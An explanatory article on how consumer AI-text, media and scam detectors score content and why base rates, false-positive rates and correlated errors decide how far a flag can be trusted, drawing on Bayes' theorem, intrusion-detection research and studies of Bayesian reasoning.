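# Base rates, false alarms and trust in consumer AI-detection tools

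## What detection tools report and the two ways they fail

Consumer AI-detection tools help people decide whether to trust content on their screens. Some estimate whether an AI system produced a text, picture or voice. Others use AI to judge whether a message, call or web page is an attempt at fraud. Both kinds can fail in two ways: they can flag something innocent, or they can miss what they were built to catch.

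Consumers encounter three kinds of detection tools. AI-text detectors estimate whether a language model wrote a text. A well-known example is GPTZero, a website where anyone can paste in text to check. Media detectors estimate whether AI generated an image, video or voice. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* describes one in the Gemini app, where signed-in users can upload a file and ask whether AI made it. The third kind warns of scams and of phishing, in which messages pose as a trusted sender to steal passwords or money. One example is Scam Detection in Google Messages, a texting app for Android phones. According to Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android*, it looks for suspicious patterns in conversations with people outside the user's contacts and warns of a likely scam. The feature is meant to catch fraud, whether a person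 or an AI wrote the message.

Lawmakers have begun to require or encourage public access to media detectors. Since 2 August 2026, California has required generative-AI providers with more than one million monthly users to offer a free public detection tool, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that the requirement covers images, video and audio but not text. The EU has a voluntary code, announced in June in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). Signatories must supply detection mechanisms and present the results clearly. The code makes tools that work on content stripped of its marking optional, on the grounds that they are too immature, according to Slaughter and May's *Transparency of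 AI-generated content*.

That exemption matters because media detectors work in two different ways. EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reviewed public detection tools after the summer. Most of them look for a watermark, a hidden signal that a company's own generator left in the file, or for metadata about the file's origin. Nvidia's detector instead analyses statistical traces that AI video tends to carry, whichever model made it. Finding no watermark establishes very little. Google tells users that a missing watermark means Google's AI did not make the item, though another system might have. But Google also says further down the same page that a watermark can go undetected after many alterations, so a missing watermark does not rule out Google's AI.

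### From an item to a label

Turnitin, whose software many instructors use to check submissions, has published most of how its English-language detector, updated in October 2026, processes a student's essay. The software first discards text that does not look like prose, such as headings, lists, references, tables and code. If fewer than 300 words remain, it stops. Otherwise, a model gives each remaining sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account.

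Detection tools rely mainly on word probability. A language model writes by picking likely next words, so its prose tends to be more evenly predictable than a person's. The usual measure is perplexity, which is roughly how improbable a sequence of words is according to a given language model. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (Hao, 2026) describes two ways of turning such cues into a score. Developers can measure chosen features, including perplexity and style, and train a classifier on them, or they can train a language model directly on labelled essays so that it learns its own cues. The second method is usually slightly more accurate but much harder to explain. With either method, predictable text may still have a human author. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) notes that people writing in a second language, or in a technical field with stock phrasing, also produce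 predictable sentences.

The tool then applies a threshold, the score above which it raises a flag. Turnitin labels every sentence that scores above its threshold as AI and reports the percentage of sentences labelled. If 14 of an essay's 40 usable sentences score above the threshold, the instructor sees 35%, whether those sentences exceeded it narrowly or easily. If only six do, the result is 15%, and the instructor sees an asterisk instead of a number because the company found false alarms more common below 20%, as Turnitin's *Using the AI Writing Report* explains. The instructor then sets another cut-off by deciding what percentage warrants a conversation. Pangram's *What does your AI detection score mean?* (2026), a guide from a rival company, suggests that scores above 60% often do, but says no universal number exists.

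Media detectors work the same way. Hive, which sells detection to online platforms, returns scores that sum to 1. The sample output in Hive's *AI-Generated and Deepfake Content Detection Playground* gives an image 0.98 for "not AI-generated" and 0.02 for "AI-generated". The customer sets the threshold, and Hive recommends 0.9 for images in *Image and Video Detection*. It recommends flagging a video as AI-generated if a single frame reaches 0.9, so a long clip has more chances of a false alarm than a short one. For deepfake video, where AI has mapped one person's face onto another's, it recommends flagging the clip if two consecutive frames, or 5% of all frames, reach 0.5.

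The same score can get different labels even within one company. Reality Defender, another seller of deepfake detection, sorts its scores into authentic, suspicious and artificial. Finn's *How do I interpret model scores (%) for image, video and audio?* lists the company's score bands, and 60% is in the suspicious band for a voice recording but in the artificial band for a photograph.

Scam warnings usually don't show users the underlying score. According to Google, a Pixel phone shows a red icon and a button marked "Likely scam", but no percentage. *Using AI to stop tech support scams in Chrome* (Bawa, Lim and Lu, 2025) describes how the Chrome browser decides whether to show a warning. When a page does something typical of tech-support fraud, such as locking the keyboard, a small language model on the device extracts signals, including the page's apparent intent. Google's Safe Browsing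 service combines these with other information about the site, and if it judges the page a likely scam, Chrome covers it with a warning. McAfee, a security company, lets users of its Scam Detector choose High, Balanced or Low sensitivity, which in effect lets them move the threshold without seeing a score.

### What "98% AI" measures

A score of "98% AI" is seldom the probability that the item came from a machine, though most people will read it that way. Schnell lists other things the figure might be, including a transformed model score, a percentile against some reference collection and a share of sentences.

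On a Turnitin report, 98% would mean that nearly all the usable sentences cleared the threshold. On GPTZero, it would be the model's confidence in its classification of the whole text, and the company warns that "100% AI" does not mean that AI wrote every sentence. Pangram's percentage, like Turnitin's, is a share of the text, so 30% on a ten-page paper means about three pages, and confidence is shown separately. Pangram's guide presents this as how AI percentages work in general, which would mislead anyone who applied it to GPTZero. Pangram's programming interface returns a different quantity. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) explains that a score of 0.65 there means "moderately AI-assisted". Reality Defender's percentage is also a confidence score, and *How should we interpret results?* (Hsieh) explains that 80% does not mean that AI made 80% of the file.

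GPTZero comes closest to offering the number people want, the probability that a particular text is AI-written. Adam points out in *How the Best AI Detector Provides Interpretable Scores*, a post on the company's site, that an older score of "50%" could mean either that a document had an even chance of being AI-written or that half of it was AI-written. The company therefore separated the two and calibrated its scores so that predictions of 79% should be right about 79% of the time on similar documents. But Schnell argues that a detector calibrated on a collection that is half AI-written may not be calibrated for a classroom where AI essays are much rarer or much more common. Converting a score into the probability that a particular essay is AI-written requires Bayes' theorem and an estimate of how common such essays are, which can't come from the essay itself.

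Even a sound probability would not be enough to support an accusation. Schnell sets out the steps: from resemblance to machine prose, to a machine source, to a claim about what one person did, to a claim that the person broke a rule. Each step needs its own evidence. For example, a student who uses a permitted grammar tool may leave machine traces without breaking any rule.

### The four outcomes

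A tool either flags a text or doesn't, and the text was written either by AI or by a person, so there are four possible outcomes. Suppose a detector checks 1,000 essays, and AI wrote 100 of them (these figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy).

| | AI-made | Human-written | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 (correct flags) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| Not flagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (correctly cleared) | 875 |
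| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A false positive, or false alarm, is a flag on an item that is genuine, human-written or harmless. A false negative, or miss, is an AI-made or malicious item that goes unflagged. Every standard measure of a detector's errors is one number in this table divided by another.

| Measure | Meaning | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate (prevalence) | Share of checked items that really are AI-made | 100 / 1,000 = 10% |
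| Sensitivity (recall) | Share of AI-made items that get a flag | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Miss rate | Share of AI-made items that get no flag | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| Specificity | Share of human-written items that get no flag | 855 / 900 = 95% |
| False-positive rate | Share of human-written items that get a flag | 45 / 900 = 5% |
| Positive predictive value (precision) | Share of flags that are correct | 80 / 125 = 64% |
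| False-alarm ratio | Share of flags that are wrong | 45 / 125 = 36% |
| Negative predictive value | Share of "clean" results that are correct | 855 / 875 = 97.7% |

The 45 wrongly flagged essays in this list are 5% of all the human-written essays and 36% of all the flags. The first figure is the false-positive rate, which matters to an honest student wondering about the risk of being flagged. The second is the false-alarm ratio, which matters to an instructor deciding whether to believe a flag. Someone who reads "5% false positives" as "95% of flags are right" has confused the two, since only 64% of the flags in this example are right.

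The names of the two error measures are easy to confuse. Weather forecasters use "false alarm ratio" for the share of warnings that prove wrong and "false alarm rate" for the share of non-events that drew a warning. EUMeTrain's training page *False Alarm Ratio (FAR), Post AGreement (PAG) and False alarm rate (F)* gives both formulas. The National Weather Service's *Glossary Forecast Verification Metrics* cautions readers against confusing the two, but it lists the perfect score for the ratio as 1. A forecaster with no false alarms would score 0. *Famous Errors in Statistics*, from a statistics-teaching site, recommends "false alarm rate" for the share of flags that are wrong, which forecasters call the ratio. GPTZero advertises a low "false positive ratio", which could mean either quantity. Readers need to know the denominator to tell which quantity a figure measures.

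The table also assumes that every text is either AI-made or human-written, and that every result is either flagged or clean. If a person wrote a draft and a chatbot polished it, the evaluator has to define which column it belongs in. Some tools also return results such as "suspicious" or "uncertain". An evaluator who counts these as flags will report more false positives and fewer misses than one who counts them as clean.

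Moving the threshold trades one error for the other. A stricter one would shrink the 45 and swell the 20. Turnitin says openly that it accepts more misses to keep false alarms down, so that a paper it marks as 50% AI could contain as much as 65%. Better engineering can reduce both errors, but only to a limit, which Schnell derives for an idealised case. Let half of all texts come from humans and half from AI, and let the detector know exactly how likely each source is to produce any given text. Its lowest possible average error is then

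R = ½ × [1 − TV(H, A)]

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the human and AI distributions lie. It is 0 when they are identical and 1 when no text could come from both. At a distance of 0.8, even this ideal detector gets 10% of texts wrong. A longer text can supply more evidence and so increase the distance.

To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the AUC (area under the curve), as Hao does. It is the chance that a randomly chosen AI-made item scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 means guessing. But a user gets results at only one threshold, and a high AUC does not show how many innocent people the tool flags at that threshold.

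False positives are easier to measure than misses because a tester can assemble a control sample, a set of items known to be genuine, on which every flag is an error. Turnitin runs its detector on about 700,000 academic papers from before the release of ChatGPT. Such a sample gives a false-positive rate for that kind of writing, but it cannot give a miss rate or a false-alarm ratio because it contains no AI text.

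### Who bears the errors

A false positive from an AI-text detector mainly harms the writer, who usually neither chose the tool nor set its threshold. Masrour and colleagues, who build Pangram, list reputational damage and emotional trauma among the possible harms of a false accusation. A missed detection harms the instructor, who grades work the student did not do, and the honest students in the same class. It also harms readers who mistake a machine-written article or product review for an account of someone's experience.

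When detection tools misjudge images, video or voices, more of the harm falls on the audience. Flagging real footage as AI-generated hurts the person who filmed it and anyone who needs it as evidence, and it leads viewers to dismiss something that happened. Missing a fake leaves viewers deceived and harms the person whose face or voice the forger copied.

When a scam detector makes either kind of error, the user bears most of the harm. A miss can cost them their savings, and a false alarm can lead them to ignore a real message from their bank, which also harms the bank. Users have some control over the balance between the two errors, through settings like McAfee's or by overruling a warning, but overruling carries a risk. Google warns that marking a message "Not a scam" on a Pixel phone turns off Scam Detection for that conversation for a while. A user who does this, whether the alarm was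 false or they only believed it was, gets no warning if the same sender asks for money during that time.

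## How the base rate decides what a flag means

Sensitivity and the false-positive rate measure how a tool performs on items whose origin the tester already knows. A user has only the result and wants to know how likely the item is to be AI-made. Working that out also requires the base rate, and a change in the base rate can affect the answer more than a large improvement in the tool.

Schnell shows this with an imaginary detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human-written ones. Suppose it checks 10,000 essays and AI wrote 1% of them. It flags 95 of the 100 AI essays, but also 495 of the 9,900 human essays because there are so many of them. Of its 590 flags, 95 are correct, or about 16%. Now suppose AI wrote half of the 10,000. The same detector flags 4,750 of the 5,000 AI essays and 250 of the 5,000 human ones, so 95% of its flags are correct.

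Bayes' theorem does the same calculation with shares instead of counts. If π is the base rate, the positive predictive value (PPV) is

PPV = (π × sensitivity) / [π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate]

The numerator is the share of all items that are AI-made and flagged, and the denominator adds the share that are human-written and flagged. With π = 0.01, the result is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.0495), which is Schnell's 95 out of 590.

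### Odds and the break-even point

The theorem is easier to use with odds. A base rate of 1% means odds of 1 to 99 that an item is AI-made. If we divide the chance that a flagged item is AI-made by the chance that it isn't, the total number of flags cancels out, which leaves

odds after a flag = odds before × (sensitivity / false-positive rate)

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the likelihood ratio. For Schnell's detector it is 95/5, or 19, so a flag multiplies the odds by 19 whatever the base rate. At a 1% base rate, a flag turns odds of 1 to 99 into 19 to 99, a probability of 16%. At a 50% base rate, it turns even odds into 19 to 1, a probability of 95%.

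Reducing false alarms would raise the ratio for Schnell's detector far more than catching the AI essays it misses. If the detector caught every AI essay, the ratio would rise from 19 to 20. If it still caught 95% of AI essays but flagged only 1% of human essays, the ratio would rise to 95.

The table below gives the share of flags that are correct for a tool that catches 90% of its targets. The last column gives the base rate at which half the flags are correct.

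| False-positive rate | Base rate 0.1% | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% | Break-even base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.8% | 15% | 67% | 95% | 5.3% |
| 1% | 8.3% | 48% | 91% | 99% | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.011% |

The break-even column follows from the odds form. Most flags are right only if the odds after a flag are better than even, which requires

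odds before > false-positive rate / sensitivity

If a tool has a 1% false-positive rate and 90% sensitivity, a flag is more likely to be right than wrong only if the odds that the item was AI-generated were better than 1 to 90 before the tool checked it. As a rough rule, for any tool that catches most of its targets, most flags are wrong if the target is rarer than the false-positive rate.

At break-even, half of all flags are still wrong. For 95% of flags to be right, the odds that a text is AI-written, before it is checked, must be 19 times higher than at break-even. That requires a base rate of about 17% for the tool with a 1% false-positive rate and about 51% for the tool with a 5% rate.

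When AI-written essays are rare, the reliability of a flag depends heavily on the false-positive rate, and low rates are hard to measure. Suppose a detector flags none of 300 human-written essays. A tool that wrongly flags 1% of such essays would pass that test about 5% of the time, so the result is only weak evidence that the rate is lower. At a base rate of 0.1%, a flag is very likely wrong if the false-positive rate is 1% and probably right if it is 0.01%, but a few hundred essays are too few to establish the lower rate.

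### What a clean result is worth

The same reasoning applies when the tool raises no flag:

odds after a clean result = odds before × (miss rate / specificity)

For the tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, a clean result multiplies the odds that an item is AI-made by 0.10/0.99, cutting them about tenfold. At a 1% base rate, about one in 1,000 cleared items is AI-made. At 10% it is about one in 90, and at 50% about one in 11. The false-positive rate hardly matters here. At a 50% base rate, raising it from 1% to 5% increases the AI-made share of cleared items from 9.2% to 9.5%.

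A high negative predictive value can be weak evidence that a detector works when AI made few of the items. If AI made 1% of them, a detector that never flagged anything would be correct for 99% of the items it cleared. A clean result is informative to the extent that it lowers the odds that AI made the item, which depends on how often the tool misses AI-made items.

This matters most to people who already have a reason to worry. Suppose someone gets a message that appears to come from their bank and thinks there's a 50% chance it's a scam. They run it through a checker that catches half of all scams and wrongly flags 1% of real messages. A clean result lowers the chance of a scam to 34%, which is still too high to safely enter a password. Yet the checker's maker could truthfully advertise that more than 99% of its clean results are correct, if scams made up 1% of the messages it usually checks.

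### Checking everyone or only suspects

*Doctor, what does my positive test mean?*, an article on medical screening, stresses that prevalence is a property of the people who take a test, not of the test. Its example is a prenatal test for certain chromosomal abnormalities, which affect about 1 in 1,000 fetuses when the mother is 20 and 1 in 38 when she is 42. A positive result is right 2% of the time for young mothers and 34% of the time in the higher-risk group. Both figures fit a test whose positive result multiplies the odds of an abnormality by about 20.

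An instructor can change the base rate in a similar way, by choosing which essays to check. In an invented example, AI wrote 100 of 2,000 essays, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate. If the instructor checks every essay, the tool flags 90 AI essays and 95 human ones, so just under half its flags are right. Now suppose 20 of the AI essays and 19 of the human essays cite a source that doesn't exist. If the instructor checks only those 39, the tool flags 18 AI essays and about one human essay, so 95% of its flags are right. However, the other 80 AI essays go unchecked.

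This works only if the grounds for suspicion are separate from what the detector measures. A nonexistent source meets that condition because it has little to do with how predictable the sentences are. If an instructor picks out essays because they read smoothly, the false-positive rate among them will be higher than the advertised average, since smooth prose tends to be predictable. Multiplying the odds by the advertised ratio would then count the same evidence twice. Suspicion based on prejudice, for example against students who write in a second language, is even worse because it adds no evidence and leads instructors to check the kind of writing the tool is more likely to get wrong.

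The person reading a result seldom knows the base rate precisely, and measuring it is a separate problem, but a range is often enough for an instructor, for example, to decide how to respond to a flag. If AI wrote between 2% and 10% of the essays in a course, a flag from a tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate is right between 65% and 91% of the time, depending on where in that range the course lies.

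### Many checks

A false-positive rate of 1% applies to each check, and people who use detectors usually run many. If an instructor checks 40 human-written essays and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ = 33%

At a 5% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false positive in the class would be 87%. Keeping that chance below 5% would require a false-positive rate of about 0.13% per essay.

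The same formula gives a 33% chance that an honest student who submits 40 essays over a degree will get at least one false flag. But it assumes that false flags are independent, which is doubtful here because the essays share an author. Suppose instead that the tool wrongly flags 20% of the essays by one student in 20, whose style resembles a chatbot's, and never wrongly flags anyone else. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but now only about 5% of honest students get a false flag, and those students get eight on average.

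How much weight an instructor should give a second flag on the same student depends on whether the tool's errors are random. If they were, two flags from a tool with a 1% false-positive rate would be very strong evidence, since the tool would wrongly flag both essays in only one of every 10,000 pairs written by humans. If errors depend on the writer's style, the second flag adds much less, because an honest student who has had one false flag is likely to get another.

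### Agreement between two tools

Someone who doubts a flag may try a second detector. If two tools each have 90% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, and AI wrote 100 of 10,000 essays, a flag from one tool is right 15% of the time. If the tools err independently, both flag 81 of the 100 AI essays and about 25 of the 9,900 human ones, so a double flag is right 77% of the time.

Errors on the same text are unlikely to be independent, and even a weak correlation does a lot of damage. If f is each tool's false-positive rate and ρ is the correlation between their flags on human-written essays, the share of human essays that both tools flag is

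f² + ρ × f × (1 − f)

With ρ = 0.1, the share of human essays that both tools wrongly flag rises from 0.25% to 0.73%. The number of false double flags rises from 25 to 72, and only 53% of double flags are right. If each tool flags half of the human essays that the other wrongly flags (ρ ≈ 0.47), only 25% of double flags are right. If the tools always agree, the second adds no information, and the percentage returns to 15%.

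AI-text detectors have shown this kind of correlation. Schnell recounts a 2023 experiment in which Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 human-written essays by non-native English speakers. The average false-positive rate was 61.3%. If the errors had been independent at that average rate, all seven detectors would have flagged the same three or so essays at most. They all flagged 18, and those 18 had significantly lower perplexity. Schnell cautions that the error rates may not apply to current tools. But two current tools that both rely on word probability could still flag the same human writer for the same reason.

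Trying tools until one of them raises a flag increases the chance of a false alarm. If five independent tools each have a 5% false-positive rate, 23% of human-written essays will get at least one flag. A person who checks an essay on five such websites and remembers only the one that flagged it is in effect using a single detector with a 23% false-positive rate.

Repeating a check can help when the new result adds new evidence. In a discussion of medical screening, Timmerman Report describes Balayla's mathematical argument that repeated tests can progressively raise the positive predictive value "under appropriate assumptions". Running the same essay through the same detector twice doesn't meet those assumptions in any useful sense. Schnell suggests using a different kind of evidence. An instructor could ask the student to explain why they chose an example or to defend the argument under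 a new assumption. The answers can also mislead, since they depend on nerves and verbal fluency, but those errors have a different source from the detector's.

### When a flag justifies acting

Knowing that a flag is 91% likely to be right doesn't settle what to do about it. That depends on how bad each mistake would be. Let C_FP be the harm from acting against an innocent item and C_FN the harm from leaving a real target alone, and treat correct decisions as costless. If p is the probability that the item is a target, acting does an average harm of (1 − p) × C_FP, and doing nothing does an average harm of p × C_FN. Acting does less harm when

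p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, which is the break-even rule again.

If losing a real message in a spam folder is nine times as bad as seeing one piece of spam in the inbox, the filter should move a message only when the probability of spam is above 9/(9 + 1), or 90%. By the same calculation, the threshold for a misconduct charge is 99% if charging an honest student is 99 times as bad as letting one AI-written essay through. These ratios are value judgements, and a student and an instructor might choose very different ones.

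A flag from the tool with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate multiplies the odds that AI wrote the essay by 90. This takes the probability past the 90% threshold if the base rate is above about 9%, but past the 99% threshold only if the base rate is above about 52%. When AI wrote 10% of the essays, the probability after a flag is 91%, as shown in the table. That would be enough to move a message to the spam folder but not nearly enough to charge a student.

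A milder response is justified at a lower probability. If an unnecessary conversation with an honest student is a quarter as bad as missing an AI-written essay, a 20% chance that the essay is AI-written is enough to justify the conversation. A phishing warning that takes a few seconds to read might be worth showing at 2%, even though 49 out of 50 warnings would be false. But this holds only while people still pay attention to the warnings.

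Companies that sell detectors can't apply this rule for a customer, because they know neither the customer's base rate nor what the customer will do with a flag. They can instead cap the false-positive rate, at a level such as 1% of human-written texts, and set the threshold to catch as much AI text as possible within that cap. Meeting the cap requires only a control sample. It also gives every honest writer in the tested population the same average risk of being flagged, regardless of how many others use AI.

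The cost rule doesn't have that last property. Written as a threshold on the evidence in the text, it flags an item when

likelihood ratio > (C_FP / C_FN) × (1 − π) / π

Under the cost rule, a misconduct charge requires the text to be 891 times as probable if AI wrote it as if a human did when the base rate is 10%, but only 99 times as probable when the base rate is 50%. So if cheating spreads through a class, a school following the rule will convict an honest student on weaker evidence than before because of what their classmates did, and the student could reasonably object. A cap alone doesn't control the share of flags that are wrong. In the 1% row of the table, that share runs from 1% when half the essays are AI-written to 92% when one in 1,000 is. A school can use both the cap, to limit how often honest students get a flag, and the cost rule, to decide how serious a response a flag can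 support.

### Axelsson's argument about intrusion alarms

Computer-security researchers met this problem long before consumer AI detectors existed. An intrusion-detection system monitors network activity and raises an alarm when something looks like an attack. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson argued that the false-alarm rate limits the usefulness of such a system far more than its ability to recognise attacks does.

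Axelsson considers a hypothetical site with a few dozen users, whose computers write about a million log entries a day. He assumes two attempted intrusions a day, each leaving traces in about ten entries, so 2 entries in 100,000 belong to an attack. If a detection system catches every intrusion and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it catches a more realistic 70%, that share drops only to 58%. But if the false-positive rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms are genuine, even if the system misses nothing. The absence of an alarm is almost always correct, whatever the detection rate, because nearly everything on the network is harmless.

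Axelsson compared this requirement with published tests of real systems. Several had false-positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high, so only between 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000 of their alarms would have been genuine. The best systems came close to the requirement. Axelsson suspected that one of the tests made them look better than they were, because the attacks varied between training and testing while the harmless background traffic probably did not. A system that had learned to recognize that traffic would have raised few false alarms.

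The detection rates in those tests are out of date, but the conclusion about measurement still applies. Axelsson argues for judging false alarms against the number of intrusions one expects to find, rather than the number of harmless events. Even an apparently excellent false-positive rate of 0.1% produces about 100 false alarms per 100,000 harmless events.

The weakest part of the argument is its inputs. Axelsson calls the assumed frequencies subjective and notes that the unit of analysis is a choice. The calculation treats ten log entries as one event, and a different grouping would give a different base rate. Companies that make consumer tools also choose whether to count scams per message or per conversation, and synthetic video per frame or per clip. A false-positive rate is only comparable with a base rate that uses the same unit.

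The site in the example has one security officer, who also has other work. Axelsson knew of no experiments on how many false alarms such a person would tolerate, and turned to research on control rooms in power stations and mills. That research suggested that most operators lose faith in an alarm before half its warnings are false. But *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that ignoring every alarm makes the system useless, while acting on every alarm is expensive. It proposes policies that include a waiting time before the response.

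### Whether people take the base rate into account

The best-known evidence that people get this arithmetic wrong comes from medicine. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1995), in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*, describe a 1978 study in which Casscells, Schoenberger and Grayboys gave staff at Harvard Medical School a problem about a screening test, which the staff found very hard. They also cite a 1982 report by Eddy on a mammography problem. In their version of the problem, 1% of the women have breast cancer, and the test catches 80% of cancers but gives a false positive for 9.6% of healthy women, so a woman who tests positive has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. Eddy reported that 95 out of 100 physicians estimated the chance at between 70% and 80%.

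A 2014 survey at a single hospital found the same mistake. It asked how likely a person who tested positive was to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000, when about 50 of the other 999 would also test positive. The correct answer was about 2%, but the most common answer was 95%, according to Science News' *Doctors flunk quiz on screening-test math*. The emergency-medicine site Sinai EM reports that under a quarter of the respondents, who were 24 attending physicians, 26 residents and a handful of medical students, answered correctly.

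Gigerenzer and Hoffrage suspected that people struggled because the problem was stated in percentages. They argued that people learn from experience by counting cases and so should do better with counts. Of 1,000 women, 10 have cancer, and 8 of those test positive. Of the 990 without cancer, 95 also test positive. So 8 of the 103 women who test positive have cancer. Counts like these, which all come from one imagined group of people, are called natural frequencies. They already include the base rate, so nobody has to multiply by it.

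In a test of this idea, 60 students at the University of Salzburg worked on 15 problems, each in two of four versions. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the student's notes showed a valid method. With the usual three pieces of information, students solved 16% of the problems stated as probabilities and 46% of those stated as natural frequencies, which are actual counts. When the problems gave only the two numbers needed for the final division, the figures were 28% and 50%. In a smaller study of 15 students, writing "1% of women" instead of "the probability is 1%", without using counts, made no difference.

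Gigerenzer and Hoffrage (1999) report a similar gain among physicians: 8% came close to the right answer on the mammography problem with probabilities, and 46% did with frequencies. A later meta-analysis by McDowell and Jacobs, cited by Weber, Binder and Krauss (2018) in *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies*, put the averages lower, at 4% with probabilities and 24% with natural frequencies. Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who failed had converted the natural frequencies back into probabilities, the form they knew from school. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, studied 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

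In the general population, stating a problem in counts rather than probabilities may not help by itself. Sirota, Navarrete and Juanchich (2024), in *When intuitive Bayesians need to be good readers*, ran seven experiments with 4,909 adults. With wording from earlier studies, between 1% and 4% of people solved problems stated in natural frequencies, hardly better than with probabilities. Clearer wording raised that to between 10% and 28%. It tied each number to its group and used phrases such as "In addition to those 95 people" to signal that one group was additional to another. A company could explain its flags the same way: "Out of 1,000 essays like these, we would expect to flag 9 that AI wrote. In addition to those 9, we would expect to flag 10 that people wrote." Given these results, most readers would probably still not work out what share of the flagged essays AI wrote, so it would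 be safer to print that share too.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage describe a shortcut for estimating the share of flags that are correct, which is to divide the base rate by the false-positive rate. With a base rate of 0.1% and a false-positive rate of 5%, this gives 2%, close to the 1.8% in the table. The shortcut works only when the target is rare, the tool catches nearly all targets and most flags are false. When the base rate and the false-positive rate are both 1%, it gives 100%, but the true figure is 48%.

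Psychologists disagree about whether any of this shows that people neglect base rates in general. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, argued that researchers had overstated the idea. Koehler read the literature as showing that people almost always use base rates to some degree, and use them more when they have learned them from experience. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a published reply, called the critique persuasive but possibly exaggerated, and defended laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' theorem as a standard of good reasoning. Ashinoff, Buck and colleagues (2022), in *The effects of base rate neglect on sequential belief updating*, described the bias as pervasive, but they define it as giving prior information too little weight, which is compatible with Koehler's claim that people give it some.

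The wrong answers suggest that "neglect" is too simple an explanation. The most common mistake among the Salzburg students was to multiply the base rate by the sensitivity and stop, which uses the base rate but ignores the false alarms. In the first experiment by Sirota and colleagues, at least 70 of the 198 people who read the older frequency wording repeated the base rate and disregarded the test result. *How well do practicing radiologists interpret the results of CAD technology?* is the study closest to the situation of someone using a detection tool. Radiologists in that study judged the output of computer-aided detection software, and ignoring the base rate did not fully account for their errors either.

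Experience does seem to help. Sirota and colleagues note that people's judgments come much closer to Bayes' theorem when they see cases one after another and get feedback than when they read a summary. Email users get some of this experience because they can open the spam folder and see what the filter caught. An instructor who flags an essay may never find out who wrote it, and so can use a detector for years without learning how often its flags are right.

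## How common the target is and how that is measured

The obvious way to measure a base rate is to run a detector on a large collection and count the flags. But the share of flagged items is not the prevalence, because it includes false positives and leaves out misses. If π is the prevalence, then

flag rate = π × sensitivity + (1 − π) × false-positive rate

Solving for π gives

π = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

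Statisticians call this the Rogan–Gladen correction. The numerator removes the flags that the tool would raise even if a collection contained no AI text. Dividing by the denominator then scales up the remainder to account for the AI text that the tool misses.

Suppose a detector with 72.5% sensitivity flags 6% of a collection. The estimated prevalence of AI text is 5/71.5, or 7.0%, if the detector's false-positive rate is 1%, and 1.5/68, or 2.2%, if that rate is 4.5%. At a false-positive rate of 6%, the same flags would be consistent with no AI text. Above that, the formula gives a negative number, which means chance or an incorrect error rate has distorted the estimate.

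| Error rates | Prevalence if 6% flagged | Prevalence if 30% flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1% false positives, 72.5% sensitivity | 7.0% | 40.6% |
| 4.5% false positives, 72.5% sensitivity | 2.2% | 37.5% |
| 1% false positives, 90% sensitivity | 5.6% | 32.6% |

Raising the false-positive rate from 1% to 4.5% cuts the first estimate by two thirds but the second by less than a tenth. Raising the sensitivity to 90% cuts both by a fifth. An evaluator therefore mostly needs to know the false-positive rate when AI text is rare, while the share of AI text the detector misses matters more when it is common.

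Trends in uncorrected flag rates are also misleading. With 72.5% sensitivity and a 4.5% false-positive rate, the flag rate overstates prevalence when less than about 14% of texts are AI-written and understates it above that. Each one-point rise in prevalence adds only 0.68 points to the flag rate, so growth looks slower than it is.

### AI text on the web

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the web contains text that a language model wrote or revised. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots that Common Crawl, a nonprofit web archive, took between January 2019 and August 2026. They kept only pages with at least 500 characters of main text. Their main detector was a free, open version of Pangram. On pages containing English, they also ran Binoculars, which relies on perplexity.

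The researchers used the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as the control sample. They judged that the language models of that time had written a negligible share of the web, so they treated flags on those pages as false positives. They had set the open detector's threshold to flag 1% of the human-written texts in a benchmark. The detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only control pages and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. Binoculars flagged only 2.8% of the bilingual pages, so the high rate on these pages was specific to the open detector. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates were triggering the detector. Someone who assumed the 1% benchmark rate held for English-only pages would have made the mistake in the example above, estimating 7.0% instead of 2.2%.

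To check whether the flagged control pages contained early machine-written text, the researchers ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 randomly chosen control pages. The open detector had flagged 1,593 of them, while Pangram's flagged only two others. On one benchmark, Pangram's detector missed only 4% of the AI texts that the open one caught, so it should have found nearly all the AI text on those pages if there had been any.

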